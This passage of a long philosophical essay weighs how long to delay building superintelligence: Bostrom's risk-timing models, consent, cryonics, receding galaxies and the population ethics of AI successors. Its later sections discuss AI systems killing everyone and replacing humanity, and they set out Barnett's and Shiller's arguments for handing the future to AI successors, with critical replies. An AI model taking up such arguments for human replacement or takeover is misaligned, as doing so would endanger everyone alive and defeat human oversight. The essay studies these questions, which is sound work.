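The opposite would follow if people gained little from living much past seventy. A young person who died in a failed launch would then lose most of what makes a long life worth having, while an old person would already have had it. Bostrom doubts that people gain so little from longer lives, and suspects that those who think so are thinking of the pain and loneliness of old age. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year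 in exchange for excellent health.

### Impatience, quality of life and caution

In the basic model, a person who discounts her future should generally wait longer. She cares less about the distant centuries she would gain from a successful launch, and relatively more about the next few decades, which she would lose if the launch failed. If P is the risk of failure and ρ is her discount rate, the fall in P that justifies another year of waiting is smaller by ρP. When a risk of 50 percent declines by 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The effect is far greater when safety improves slowly. For a risk of 80 percent that declines by 1 percent a year, the same discount rate lengthens the best delay from 14 to 76 years.

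The effect of impatience can reverse if superintelligence would also make life much better, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year before it, the delay of 11.3 years falls to 6.7. However good life after the launch would be, people in this example should still wait at least about 3.6 years, because launching sooner gives them a lower chance of living to enjoy it.

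Bostrom also allows for people who value an extra decade less when they already have centuries to live. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He models this caution with relative risk aversion, the measure used in the climate models, and sets it at 0.26, based on studies of how people value years of life. This lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to a little over eight.

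This is fairly mild caution, though. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 0.26 would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet if her chance of winning were just over 60 percent. Even at Bostrom's highest setting, 0.35, she would accept it at about 64 percent. His finding that risk aversion doesn't change the overall picture therefore applies to people who are fairly willing to bet their lives. Anyone who would need, say, a 90 percent chance of winning should wait longer than he recommends in his tables.

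### Pausing at the last moment

The basic model assumes that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety always improves at the same rate. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions by dividing the future into two phases. Before anyone can build superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once someone has built it but not yet deployed it widely, researchers can test the system itself and use its abilities in their safety work. He expects very fast progress in the first weeks or months of this second phase, then slower progress as the easier problems run out. In his scenarios, the risk first falls at a rate of 70 percent a year, then 25 percent, then 5 or 10 percent, and finally 2 percent.

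The condition for waiting explains why this favors a short pause at the end. If the risk is 20 percent, and we ignore discounting and risk aversion, Bostrom's hazard of 2.5 percent means that another year of waiting must reduce the risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Progress of 25 percent a year reduces it by about 5 points, so people should wait, but progress of 5 percent reduces it by only 1 point, so they should launch. With the present death rate, however, a reduction of about 0.5 points would be enough, so they should still wait when progress is 5 percent a year.

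In many of his scenarios, Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts a few months or a few years, and that it is often worth speeding up the first phase to reach the period of rapid safety progress before more people die. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one case, superintelligence would normally become available in five years, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

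This depends heavily on the rates Bostrom assumes. If much of the important safety work had to happen before anyone built superintelligence, hurrying through the first phase would be a mistake. A delay is justified by the fall in P, but a pause might lower P less than he assumes, or not at all. He warns that research could move to less cooperative countries, or that computing power could keep growing during a pause and cause a dangerous leap afterwards.

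It might make sense to delay superintelligence by 50 years if people became confident that medicine, even without superintelligence, would cut yearly deaths from aging by 90 percent starting five years from now. Bostrom calculates that about as many people would then die during a 50-year delay as would die during a delay of less than ten years at today's death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could matter more than several of the factors he models in detail.

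### Learning whether it is safe

In the models so far, people know the risk, and it declines on schedule. This gives them a reason to wait, but they don't learn anything that could change their plans. Bostrom adds a model with safety tests, which makes the problem more like that of the dam.

At the start of the second phase, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work reduces the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30 percent chance of failing a test.

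The average risk is 50 percent at first and 40 percent by the time of the first test. People should lower their estimate to 24 percent if the system passes, because a dangerous system would probably have failed, and raise it to 64 percent if it fails. One test is fairly informative, but even several passes wouldn't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

The best plan is then to let the launch date depend on the test results, launching early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. On average, this gives people better prospects than the best fixed date, though the gains Bostrom finds are small, partly because he assumes infrequent, crude tests. As with the study of the canyon, the tests have value only if a bad result would stop the launch.

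### Killing 97 percent of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that P could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. Critics can then pose a case in which the launch would certainly kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. People would live 42 years on average, compared with 40 without the launch, so launching is better under the now-or-never model, even though almost everyone would regard it as mass murder.

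The critic can also argue that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone seems even worse than certainly killing 97 percent of people, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. So anyone who refuses to kill 97 percent, and who cares at all about future generations, should refuse the gamble too.

Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models include some of the factors it omits. He also suggests that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. A lottery would also leave victims and survivors with radically unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

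The first reply deals with the number but doesn't solve the problem. Under the timing model, the best choice in the earlier example is a launch with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone, and a launch certain to kill 19 percent of people would score exactly the same. The appeal to inequality doesn't help much either, since extinction avoids inequality only by also killing the people who would otherwise have survived. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is a stronger reply, but someone who knowingly launches a system with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

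### Consent and other people's lives

Even so, critics worry that readers will take Bostrom's models as advice. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause." If anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one perspective implies. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postpone one that includes future generations.

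Bostrom warns readers of the online version that it omits other important factors. He has also said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it is worth working out the implications of a more complicated ethics one part at a time. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy. But he also suggests a possible practical conclusion, which is to move quickly and pause briefly at the end, and nobody should adopt it without first considering the factors he left out.

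Haggstrom also objects that the models count people's well-being rather than their preferences. He suspects that most people, if asked, would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

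A critic of delay could answer that the people who die during it haven't consented either. This is true, but a few developers who launch superintelligence would expose everyone to a new danger, whereas a delay leaves people with the dangers they already face. That difference might justify asking more of those who want to launch, but it would not show that the deaths during a delay don't matter.

Many people also care about things other than how long they live. A grandfather with cancer may prefer a later launch because he wants his granddaughter to grow up. Bostrom replies that the granddaughter may want an earlier launch for her grandfather's sake, and he guesses that these preferences roughly cancel out.

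People's concerns for one another may cancel out among those now alive, but people not yet born can't return a grandfather's concern for them. Wanting humanity to continue is also a reason to reduce the risk of extinction, not to hurry. Even a modest preference for humanity's survival can greatly lengthen the best delay for people who care mostly about their own lives. If the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay for people who care only about their own lives is 9.4 years. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6.

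### Whose options remain open

A death during a delay is irreversible but leaves society's options open, which is unlikely to comfort the person who dies. Someone who rents an apartment while deciding whether to buy a house pays the rent herself and is still there to make the choice. When people postpone superintelligence, some of them die before the safer launch that benefits the others. A man who dies of cancer in the fourth year of a pause may be glad that his children will face a smaller risk, but he gets nothing in exchange for the years he might have had.

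On the person-affecting view, it is also unclear why society's options should matter in themselves. An open choice is valuable because it lets particular people live longer or better lives. The condition for waiting already counts the main benefit, which is the fall in P for everyone who survives. Tests can add to this benefit by showing people when to change their plans. But once we have counted the value of a safer and better-informed launch, adding a bonus for keeping society's options open would count that value twice.

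A failed launch of superintelligence would end everyone's options and leave nobody to reconsider. Someone who cares only about how long and how well people now alive will live should regard this as about 8 billion deaths and nothing more. At current rates, a ten-year delay would mean roughly 600 million deaths, or about 7 percent of the population. To prevent more deaths than it causes, the delay would have to reduce the probability of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points. Extinction is worse than the sum of these 8 billion deaths only if the future of humanity matters too, either because future people count or because living people want there to be some. In that case, it matters that society as a whole, and not just each of its members, still has a choice.

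### Preserving the brain

The argument so far assumes that nobody who dies can come back. Advocates of *cryonics* hope otherwise, and have their bodies or brains stored at very low temperatures after death so that future doctors might revive them. Chemical fixation might also preserve the brain's structure. If enough of a person's brain survives for a later superintelligence to restore her, then what we now call her death was not irreversible.

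Let s be the chance that someone who dies during the delay is preserved well enough for a successful superintelligence to revive her. Her expected loss from waiting another year is then multiplied by 1 − s, and the fall in P needed to justify the wait becomes m₀(1 − s)(1 − P) − m₁. At a hazard of 0.75 percent and a risk of 10 percent, an s of 0.5 reduces the required fall from 0.6 percentage points to less than 0.3.

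For the average person, s is currently close to zero, because hardly anyone signs up. Bostrom's paper omits brain preservation, but he has agreed with critics that progress in it would make longer delays better for people now alive. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods have been good enough for decades, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. People who call for a delay therefore have a good reason to pay for preservation and make it easier to get. Preservation would be a strange substitute for a cure, but it is better to offer a dying patient that than only the assurance that humanity still has its options.

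Preservation would not help everyone. Some people die where nobody can reach them in time, and others have already lost much of their brains to dementia. Those in storage also depend on strangers to look after them until somebody can revive them, and a failed launch of superintelligence could destroy them along with everyone else. A well-preserved patient could perhaps wait thirty or even three hundred years, but if reviving her takes superintelligence, someone still has to build it eventually.

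## Galaxies and starlight lost while humanity waits

While a patient in storage waited three hundred years for a cure, stars would keep burning fuel that nobody used, and more and more distant galaxies would become unreachable. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group, but the space between such groups is expanding faster and faster, so a ship that leaves too late will never reach a galaxy in another group.

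Both losses come from postponing expansion into space. Postponing a hand-over need not cause them, since humans who stayed in charge could send out machines. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks it would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans to travel between galaxies.

### Lives per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many people could have lived on the energy that stars now waste. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy clusters that includes our galaxy, at about 10¹³. He assumes that advanced engineers could use each star to power a planet-sized computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people and the supercluster 10³⁸.

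If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second. Bostrom gives the figure as about 10²⁹.

Readers who doubt that simulated people are possible can use Bostrom's lower estimate, which counts only biological humans. If 10 billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10²³, and each second of delay would mean over ten trillion (10¹³) fewer lives. He also mentions a far higher figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but does not rely on it, because it assumes that people could use all the energy that now goes to waste.

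### The shrinking affectable universe

Bostrom's estimates count only the energy wasted in a single supercluster. Ord calculates that the affectable universe, the part still within our reach, has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can observe.

A light signal sent from Earth next year will get about one light year less far than one sent today. The affectable universe therefore shrinks by about a light year in radius each year, and on average about three galaxies drop out of it. These galaxies would have taken the longest to reach. On Ord's figures, even a ship travelling at the speed of light would have needed more than 400 billion years, and by then every Sun-like star shining today will have burned out.

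The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so when the radius shrinks by a tiny fraction, the volume shrinks by three times that fraction:

yearly share lost = 3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion.

Ord calculates that each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of them, 100 million years about 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable. Slower ships could reach fewer galaxies (only a thousandth as many at a tenth of the speed of light), but the same delay would put about the same share of them out of reach.

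### How much safety is worth the wait

Suppose people can use a delay to reduce the risk of losing everything, for example by dying out before they leave Earth. If they are already almost certain to succeed, cutting the risk by one percentage point raises the number of galaxies they can expect to reach by about 1 percent, which is as much as they would lose by waiting 55 million years. If their chance of success is only 50 percent, the same cut raises the expected number by 2 percent, which offsets the loss from about 110 million years of waiting.

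Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years." He reasons from the lifespan of galaxies, which is billions of years, and 1 percent of one billion years is 10 million. His figure concerns lost time, unlike the 55 million years, which concerns lost territory.

A ten-year delay would lose about two billionths of the reachable galaxies. To make up for this, it would have to reduce the risk of losing everything by about 0.0000002 percentage points. To prevent more deaths than it caused, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points, some 40 million times as much. So the deaths of people now alive are a far more serious objection to a short delay than the loss of galaxies, at least when the alternative is a less safe launch.

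The figure of 55 million years does not include wasted starlight. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year of waiting wastes about a ten-billionth of its light. For a civilization that could live only on starlight, counting this loss would reduce the figure to roughly 35 million years.

But starlight is a small part of the energy in a star. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07 percent of its mass over its life. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light. If engineers could release the energy in this way or another, the lost starlight would hardly matter.

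### When the size of the loss matters

Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. A loss this large is sometimes a reason to hurry. Suppose a government postpones expansion by a year to give people now alive a quieter life, without making the future any safer. If we take the impersonal view and add up good lives without limit, even Bostrom's lower estimate implies that the delay loses over ten trillion lives a second, which no benefit to 8 billion people could make up for.

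The share of stars lost matters, rather than the number, when waiting and safety both affect the same future. If the universe contained twice as many stars, people would lose twice as much by waiting but also gain twice as much from each percentage point of safety, so the number of stars cancels out. This is why Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, does not think the receding galaxies call for "a grand strategy of haste." Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what people did in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. An even smaller improvement in the speed of spacecraft would be enough, because the volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed.

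The impersonal view doesn't require adding up lives without limit. Bostrom allows that extra people might add less value when there are already a great many, but thinks the waste is still enormous as long as some important part of the good keeps growing with their number. If no part kept growing, losing three galaxies would make almost no difference to a civilization with 20 billion. Someone who thinks each galaxy has a value of its own might regret every loss, but would regret losing all of them much more.

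On the person-affecting view, neither number matters much. Some people now alive might survive long enough to use astronomical resources, and Bostrom thinks they could benefit enormously, perhaps by living for billions of subjective years. But hardly any of them would be worse off with three fewer galaxies, so their reason to hurry is still that they might die before they can benefit.

### Whether delay only shifts history

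Bostrom's estimates assume that people who start a century late can't make up the time at the end. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Ord examines the opposite case, in which humanity speeds up. He imagines all progress happening a year earlier. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because the Sun burns out or an asteroid strikes, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the end, when life may be far better. But if progress also makes the end come a year earlier, they lose that year and get nothing in return. This could happen if humanity ends through nuclear war, decadence or exhausted resources.

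A one-year delay reverses these effects. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, people gain another year like the present one but lose one of the best years. If the end moves with progress, all of later history still happens, a year later, and people gain the extra year. That year is good if present life is good on balance, but anyone who thinks factory farming makes present life bad overall has a reason to hurry past it.

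Ord does not try to say which kind of ending is more likely. If the last years would be ten times as good as this one, a year's delay loses the equivalent of nine present years when the end date is fixed and gains one when it isn't. Delay therefore does harm on average if the chance of a fixed date is above 10 percent. On Bostrom's figures, the supercluster could support about 10²⁸ times as many people as are alive today, so even a tiny chance of a fixed end would make a pointless delay very harmful on average.

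Stars burn down and galaxies recede while humanity waits, so delay causes some permanent loss. But a civilization living on stored matter would last until its stores ran out. If it started a year later, it could also end a year later, losing only what had burned or drifted away during that year.

The share lost would be much larger if humanity had a fixed end date in the near future. If people had exactly a thousand years left, a ten-year delay would use up 1 percent of their future. But as Ord's Forethought essay points out, the risk of extinction from natural causes is low, so such an end is unlikely to come so soon.

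Postponing superintelligence also differs from Ord's example because it holds back one technology while others may continue to advance. If people used the time to improve safety research or political institutions, they would change what the future is like as well as when it starts.

### Other civilizations

Ord assumes in his figures for delay that there are no other civilizations. If any are spreading through space, they could take galaxies that humans would otherwise have reached first.

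Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate how common expanding civilizations are, although nobody has seen one. They start from the fact that humans seem to have appeared very early. If life has to pass through several extremely unlikely steps to reach our level, and planets around long-lived stars are habitable, most advanced life should appear long after today. They propose that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent newcomers from arising, so a civilization like ours has to appear early, before that happens.

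"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding alien civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humans could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates depend on the assumption that humanity appeared at a typical time for a civilization that goes on to expand.

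If humanity's share were also between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, it would gain far less from expansion than it would from Ord's 20 billion, but it would lose a larger fraction of its territory each year. At Ord's density of galaxies, this territory would have a radius of between about 280 million and 1.9 billion light years. If each year of delay moved its border inward by one light year on every side, the yearly loss would be between one part in 95 million and one part in 630 million. One percentage point less risk would then be worth a delay of between about 1 million and 6 million years, which is much less than 55 million but far longer than a pause of a few decades.

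A rival that started early could be a more serious problem. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) presents a model in which the first civilization to reach a galaxy keeps it. Suppose humans set out the moment they first see a rival 3 billion light years away. The rival has been expanding since that light left it. If both civilizations expand at 30 percent of the speed of light, then by Olson's formulas humans would get about 55 percent of the territory they would have had alone. At 90 percent of the speed of light, they would get only about 6 percent, because the rival's ships are close behind the light that humans saw. Two such rivals in different parts of the sky could block expansion in every direction.

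The absence of visible rivals is not very reassuring. Hanson and colleagues infer from it that expanding civilizations, if they exist, must travel very fast, so humans might get little warning. They also assume that these civilizations visibly change the galaxies they occupy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this assumption. An infrared survey found no obvious cases of a civilization turning much of its galaxy's starlight into waste heat, but it could not rule out machines that spread quietly.

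On the impersonal view, how much is lost also depends on what the rivals would do with the galaxies. A galaxy that aliens fill with happy lives is not wasted, even if humans never reach it. Matthew Barnett raises a similar challenge about AI, since a machine civilization that replaced humans would also use these resources.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Using resources later might even be better. Sandberg and colleagues propose the *aestivation hypothesis*, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, to explain why we see no aliens. Under this hypothesis, advanced civilizations have already claimed their territory and are now mostly inactive, waiting for the universe to cool.

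The reason for waiting is that erasing one bit of information requires an energy of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of physics. Even very efficient computers have to erase some bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same energy would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. If so, the mass of the Earth could power more computation in that era than the whole observable universe could today.

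The practical gain might be much smaller. Sandberg and colleagues note that below about 10⁻⁸ degrees, quantum effects replace heat as the main limit on error correction. Stopping at that temperature would still multiply the number of erasures by about 300 million. Ord warns that it may be impossible to build reliable computers that work anywhere near that cold.

Even if the full gain is possible, it gives a civilization a reason to delay using resources but not to delay collecting them. The aliens in the hypothesis expand before they go dormant. People who stayed at home would still lose the distant galaxies. They might not mind much, because a single supercluster used late could support more computation than the rest of the reachable universe used early.

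Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization gains nothing by waiting if it has not yet taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, so the energy needed to erase a bit depends on the background temperature. But the universe is still full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can erase bits until their temperatures even out, and the total number depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the background.

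If this is right, waiting does not change the value of fuel that a civilization has already secured. The only loss is the fuel that escapes before anyone secures it. Bennett and colleagues say the cooling of the universe is another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, because engineers could use even inert matter to trap radiation and exploit temperature differences later. But they warn that their model of the background radiation is crude, and that a more realistic one might undermine both their argument and the one they criticize.

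The calculations about lost galaxies also assume that the density of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, stays constant. Ord explains that if the expansion did not accelerate, there would be no limit to how many galaxies people could reach, and waiting would not put any permanently out of range. If dark energy grew stronger instead, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Humanity would then have a fixed end date, and each year of delay might use up a larger share of its future. Current measurements are consistent with constant dark energy but do not exclude the alternatives.

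### What the lost galaxies do to the choice

The loss of each galaxy is irreversible, and it also leaves fewer options, since no one can decide what to do with that galaxy anymore. But every choice about the remaining galaxies stays open.

In the dam example, waiting was better as long as it reduced the dam's later value of 8 by less than 6. A century of delay would put about one in every 55 million reachable galaxies out of range. The same proportional loss would reduce the dam's value by about 0.00000015. By contrast, an irreversible hand-over would settle who controls all 20 billion galaxies at once.

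## Successors created later or never

Bentham's Bulldog suspects that wise AI systems would use the remaining galaxies to create happy minds and that humans would not. If so, every year of human control is a year without those minds, and how bad that is depends on whether they are created later or never.

### Three ways of not existing

Suppose engineers could start up an artificial mind called Otto in 2040, as one of humanity's first successors. If people postpone the hand-over by ten years, Otto may never exist, though engineers may still create other successors of the same kind in 2050. If people refuse the hand-over permanently, neither Otto nor anyone like him will ever exist.

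The loss of one particular individual is the least troubling of these, at least in the human case. A couple who wait a year before conceiving will have a different child, because a different egg and sperm will meet. They don't usually mourn the child they would otherwise have had, and hardly anybody thinks they should.

With software, people might avoid even this loss, since engineers who have written Otto's program can store it and run it in 2050 instead. Whether they would then be running Otto depends on what makes a mind the same mind. If a mind is a pattern, such as a program with certain starting memories, then whoever runs the pattern runs Otto, and the delay only makes him start later. If a mind is a particular physical process, or if its identity depends on when and on which machine it began, then the mind that starts in 2050 is exactly like Otto but is not him, and Otto never exists.

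Copies are a problem for the pattern account. Engineers could run the program in 2040 and again in 2050, and one of the resulting minds might be miserable while the other was content. These seem to be two different minds. If so, the program alone does not determine which mind exists, and it is unclear which of the two we would get if engineers skipped the first run.

The pattern account also applies only to programs that someone has already written. Delaying superintelligence changes what researchers work on, so the program they finish in 2050 will probably not be the one they would have finished in 2040.

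This puzzle mostly doesn't matter for the main theories of population ethics. Total well-being is the same whether Otto or an equally happy stranger exists, and a theory that counts only those who will exist whatever we decide leaves Otto out. The exception is a system that already exists and has experiences, because postponing its next run is more like keeping a patient in storage than like not having a child.

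### Whether an uncreated life is a loss

On the *total view*, the simplest version of the impersonal view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, so each good life that nobody creates leaves the world worse than it could have been. If successors would have flourished and humans would never have filled the universe themselves, permanently refusing to create successors might be almost as great a disaster as extinction. Delay loses far less. It loses at most the lives that the missing years and resources could have supported, and none if the successors' whole history happens later.

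On the person-affecting view, never creating successors is no loss, since nobody is worse off for never existing. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, adds that coming into existence with a good life can still be good for someone, even though never existing would not have been bad for her.

Many people who find this convincing also believe that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be mostly misery. The *procreation asymmetry* combines the two thoughts by holding that there is a moral reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable, but that a person's future happiness is not, by itself, a reason to create her. Jan Narveson formulated the idea in 1967, and McMahan named it in 1981. If the asymmetry is correct, the happy lives that successors would have had do not by themselves make it wrong never to create them.

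McMahan finds the asymmetry compelling but extremely hard to justify. Suppose a life would contain goods worth 10 and bads worth 6. If the bads count against creating it and the goods don't count at all, there is a reason of strength 6 not to create it. Every life contains something bad, so having any child would need a justification. To avoid this, defenders of the asymmetry have to let the goods cancel the bads. But they then have to assume that the remaining 4 units of good count for nothing, which McMahan calls "strikingly ad hoc."

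One explanation is that a miserable person can complain that we created her, while nobody exists to complain that we did not. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, accepts that this would explain the asymmetry but repeats an objection from the philosopher Derek Parfit, known as the *non-identity problem*. Suppose someone can create either a person who will live thirty happy years or a different person who will live seventy. Creating the second seems better, but the first would have no complaint if she existed, because her life would be good and she could not have had a longer one.

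People who postpone a hand-over may face a choice of this kind. Successors designed hastily in 2040 might have lives that are worth living but cramped or anxious, while different successors designed in 2050 might have much better lives. If there is a reason to create the person who lives seventy years, there is a similar reason to wait for the happier successors, even if waiting does nothing for humans.

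Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to keep both intuitions. He thinks philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something to promote. On his account, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. His dissertation, *Making people happy, not making happy people* (2014), draws a parallel with promising. You have a reason to keep a promise you have made, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, we have a reason to ensure that *if* someone exists, her life goes well. We fail to do this if we create a miserable person, but we succeed equally if we create a happy person or nobody.

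Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider this more plausible than earlier defenses. But the parallel with promises will not persuade everyone, because some people think an empty universe would be worse for lacking happiness, while nobody thinks it would be worse for lacking kept promises. A forum post, *Against conditional beneficence*, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of the world with reasons that concern the people in them. It seems possible to care about people for their own sakes and still be glad to bring more of them into existence.

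McMahan looks for a better foundation in the ordinary belief that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit her. He concludes that this belief supports only a weaker asymmetry, on which we have some reason to create happy people, but less reason than we have to avoid creating miserable ones. In a later paper, *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (McMahan, 2013), he argues that we do have some reason to create happy people, and asks whether it could ever outweigh the reason to save people who already exist.

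The question is already hard when it concerns babies, and software makes it much harder because digital minds could be created in far larger numbers. Suppose creating a happy mind matters only a thousandth as much as saving a life. Creating a million happy minds would then do as much good as saving a thousand people. Anyone who accepts the weaker asymmetry therefore needs either a very steep discount or a limit on how far small reasons add up.

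### Barnett's catastrophe of replacement

Advocates of delay often borrow the argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long wait. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that this argument applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid might permanently end civilization on Earth. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, and could build their own civilization and spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement," which would be terrible for the eight billion people who died but would not leave the universe empty.

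He therefore thinks we should weigh the danger to people now alive against the benefits they could expect. He thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that reduced it by only one point would not. His estimate of nearly a billion deaths during those ten years is higher than current death rates imply, but both judgments are consistent with the earlier threshold of about 7 points for a ten-year delay.

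Barnett also doubts that delay would reduce the risk much. People made planes, elevators and anesthesia safer by using them widely and fixing what went wrong, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. This is reasonable for failures that people can fix afterward, but the catastrophe under discussion would leave nobody to fix it.

Barnett has also compared AI succession with the turnover of human generations. Even without AI, everyone now alive would eventually die and leave the world to new people who don't share all our values. He asks why, if that is acceptable, it would be so much worse for the newcomers to be machines. He suspects that the usual case for delay rests on loyalty to the human species rather than concern for anybody's welfare.

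The objection that our children do not kill us to replace us applies only to a violent takeover, not to a peaceful hand-over. Critics have a better objection, which is that generations share genes and a culture, so parents can expect their children to care about much of what they care about. Barnett answers that AI systems will not be arbitrary minds either, since people train them on human writing and try to shape their goals. He is right about that, but it does not show how closely the systems will resemble us. People also create corporations and try to shape their goals, and few would be content to leave the universe to a machine that kept maximizing some remnant of a company's profit.

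Other critics doubt that the successors would experience anything. Bostrom imagines a society full of technical marvels but with no conscious beings, which he calls "a Disneyland without children." Barnett thinks this worry assumes, without justification, that biological matter has a special quality that computers lack. Some people do assume this, but someone who believes that the right computations would produce experience on any hardware can still doubt that a particular AI system performs them.

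An advocate of delay can also accept that AI successors would have worthwhile lives. If they achieved 90 percent of the value humans would have achieved, the missing tenth would still matter far more, on the total view, than anything that happened to eight billion people. A reply to the earlier essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that which beings exist might matter much more than how many. Barnett's conclusion therefore requires successors to be about as good as humans on average, not just good enough to keep civilization going.

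He responds that nobody knows which kind of civilization would be better, so we have no reason to favor either. This might justify indifference if we had to make a permanent choice now. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, and one under AI is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150. Handing over now and never handing over are then both worth 100 on average. But if people can find out what the AI future is worth before they choose, they can expect 125, just as the planner at Hells Canyon did better by waiting to learn about the dam. Uncertainty about whether successors would be better is therefore a reason to find out before choosing, provided that people can still act on the answer.

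Barnett doubts that anyone can predict what a delay would do over billions of years. He thinks its advocates would have to show that it permanently improves the future, rather than postponing a transition that will happen anyway. But if the transition will happen anyway, the delay only means that successors will exist later. This is consistent with his own argument for speed, which is based on the benefits to people now alive.

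Many of those people want humanity to continue, and on the person-affecting view this preference counts for something. Barnett tests how much it counts by imagining two endings. In one, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone endures two brutal years and dies in pain, but new humans take their place. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right, but few people ever thought the survival of the species outweighed everything else.

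Wanting something to outlast us might even be a reason to create successors. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly by giving us a *collective afterlife*, in which human-like lives go on after our deaths. People who permanently refused to create successors would lose this source of meaning. They could still have children, which most people seem to find sufficient.

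### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, had already argued for succession without relying on any benefit to people now alive. He assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness and the capacity for love, and to leave out human vices and old age fairly easily. Such creatures could then have much better lives than ours.

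Shiller begins with a principle that most people accept. It is wrong to make future generations far worse off for a comparatively small gain to ourselves, even if our choice also changes who those generations will be. His example is continuing to heat the planet for profit. He sees no good way to accept this principle while rejecting its counterpart, that we should greatly benefit future generations when doing so takes a comparatively small sacrifice. If our choice decides which people exist, it neither lowers nor raises anyone's well-being, so we can't separate the two principles by saying that lowering well-being is worse than failing to raise it. In both cases we are choosing between a group who will live well and a different group who will live less well, and under both principles we should choose the first.

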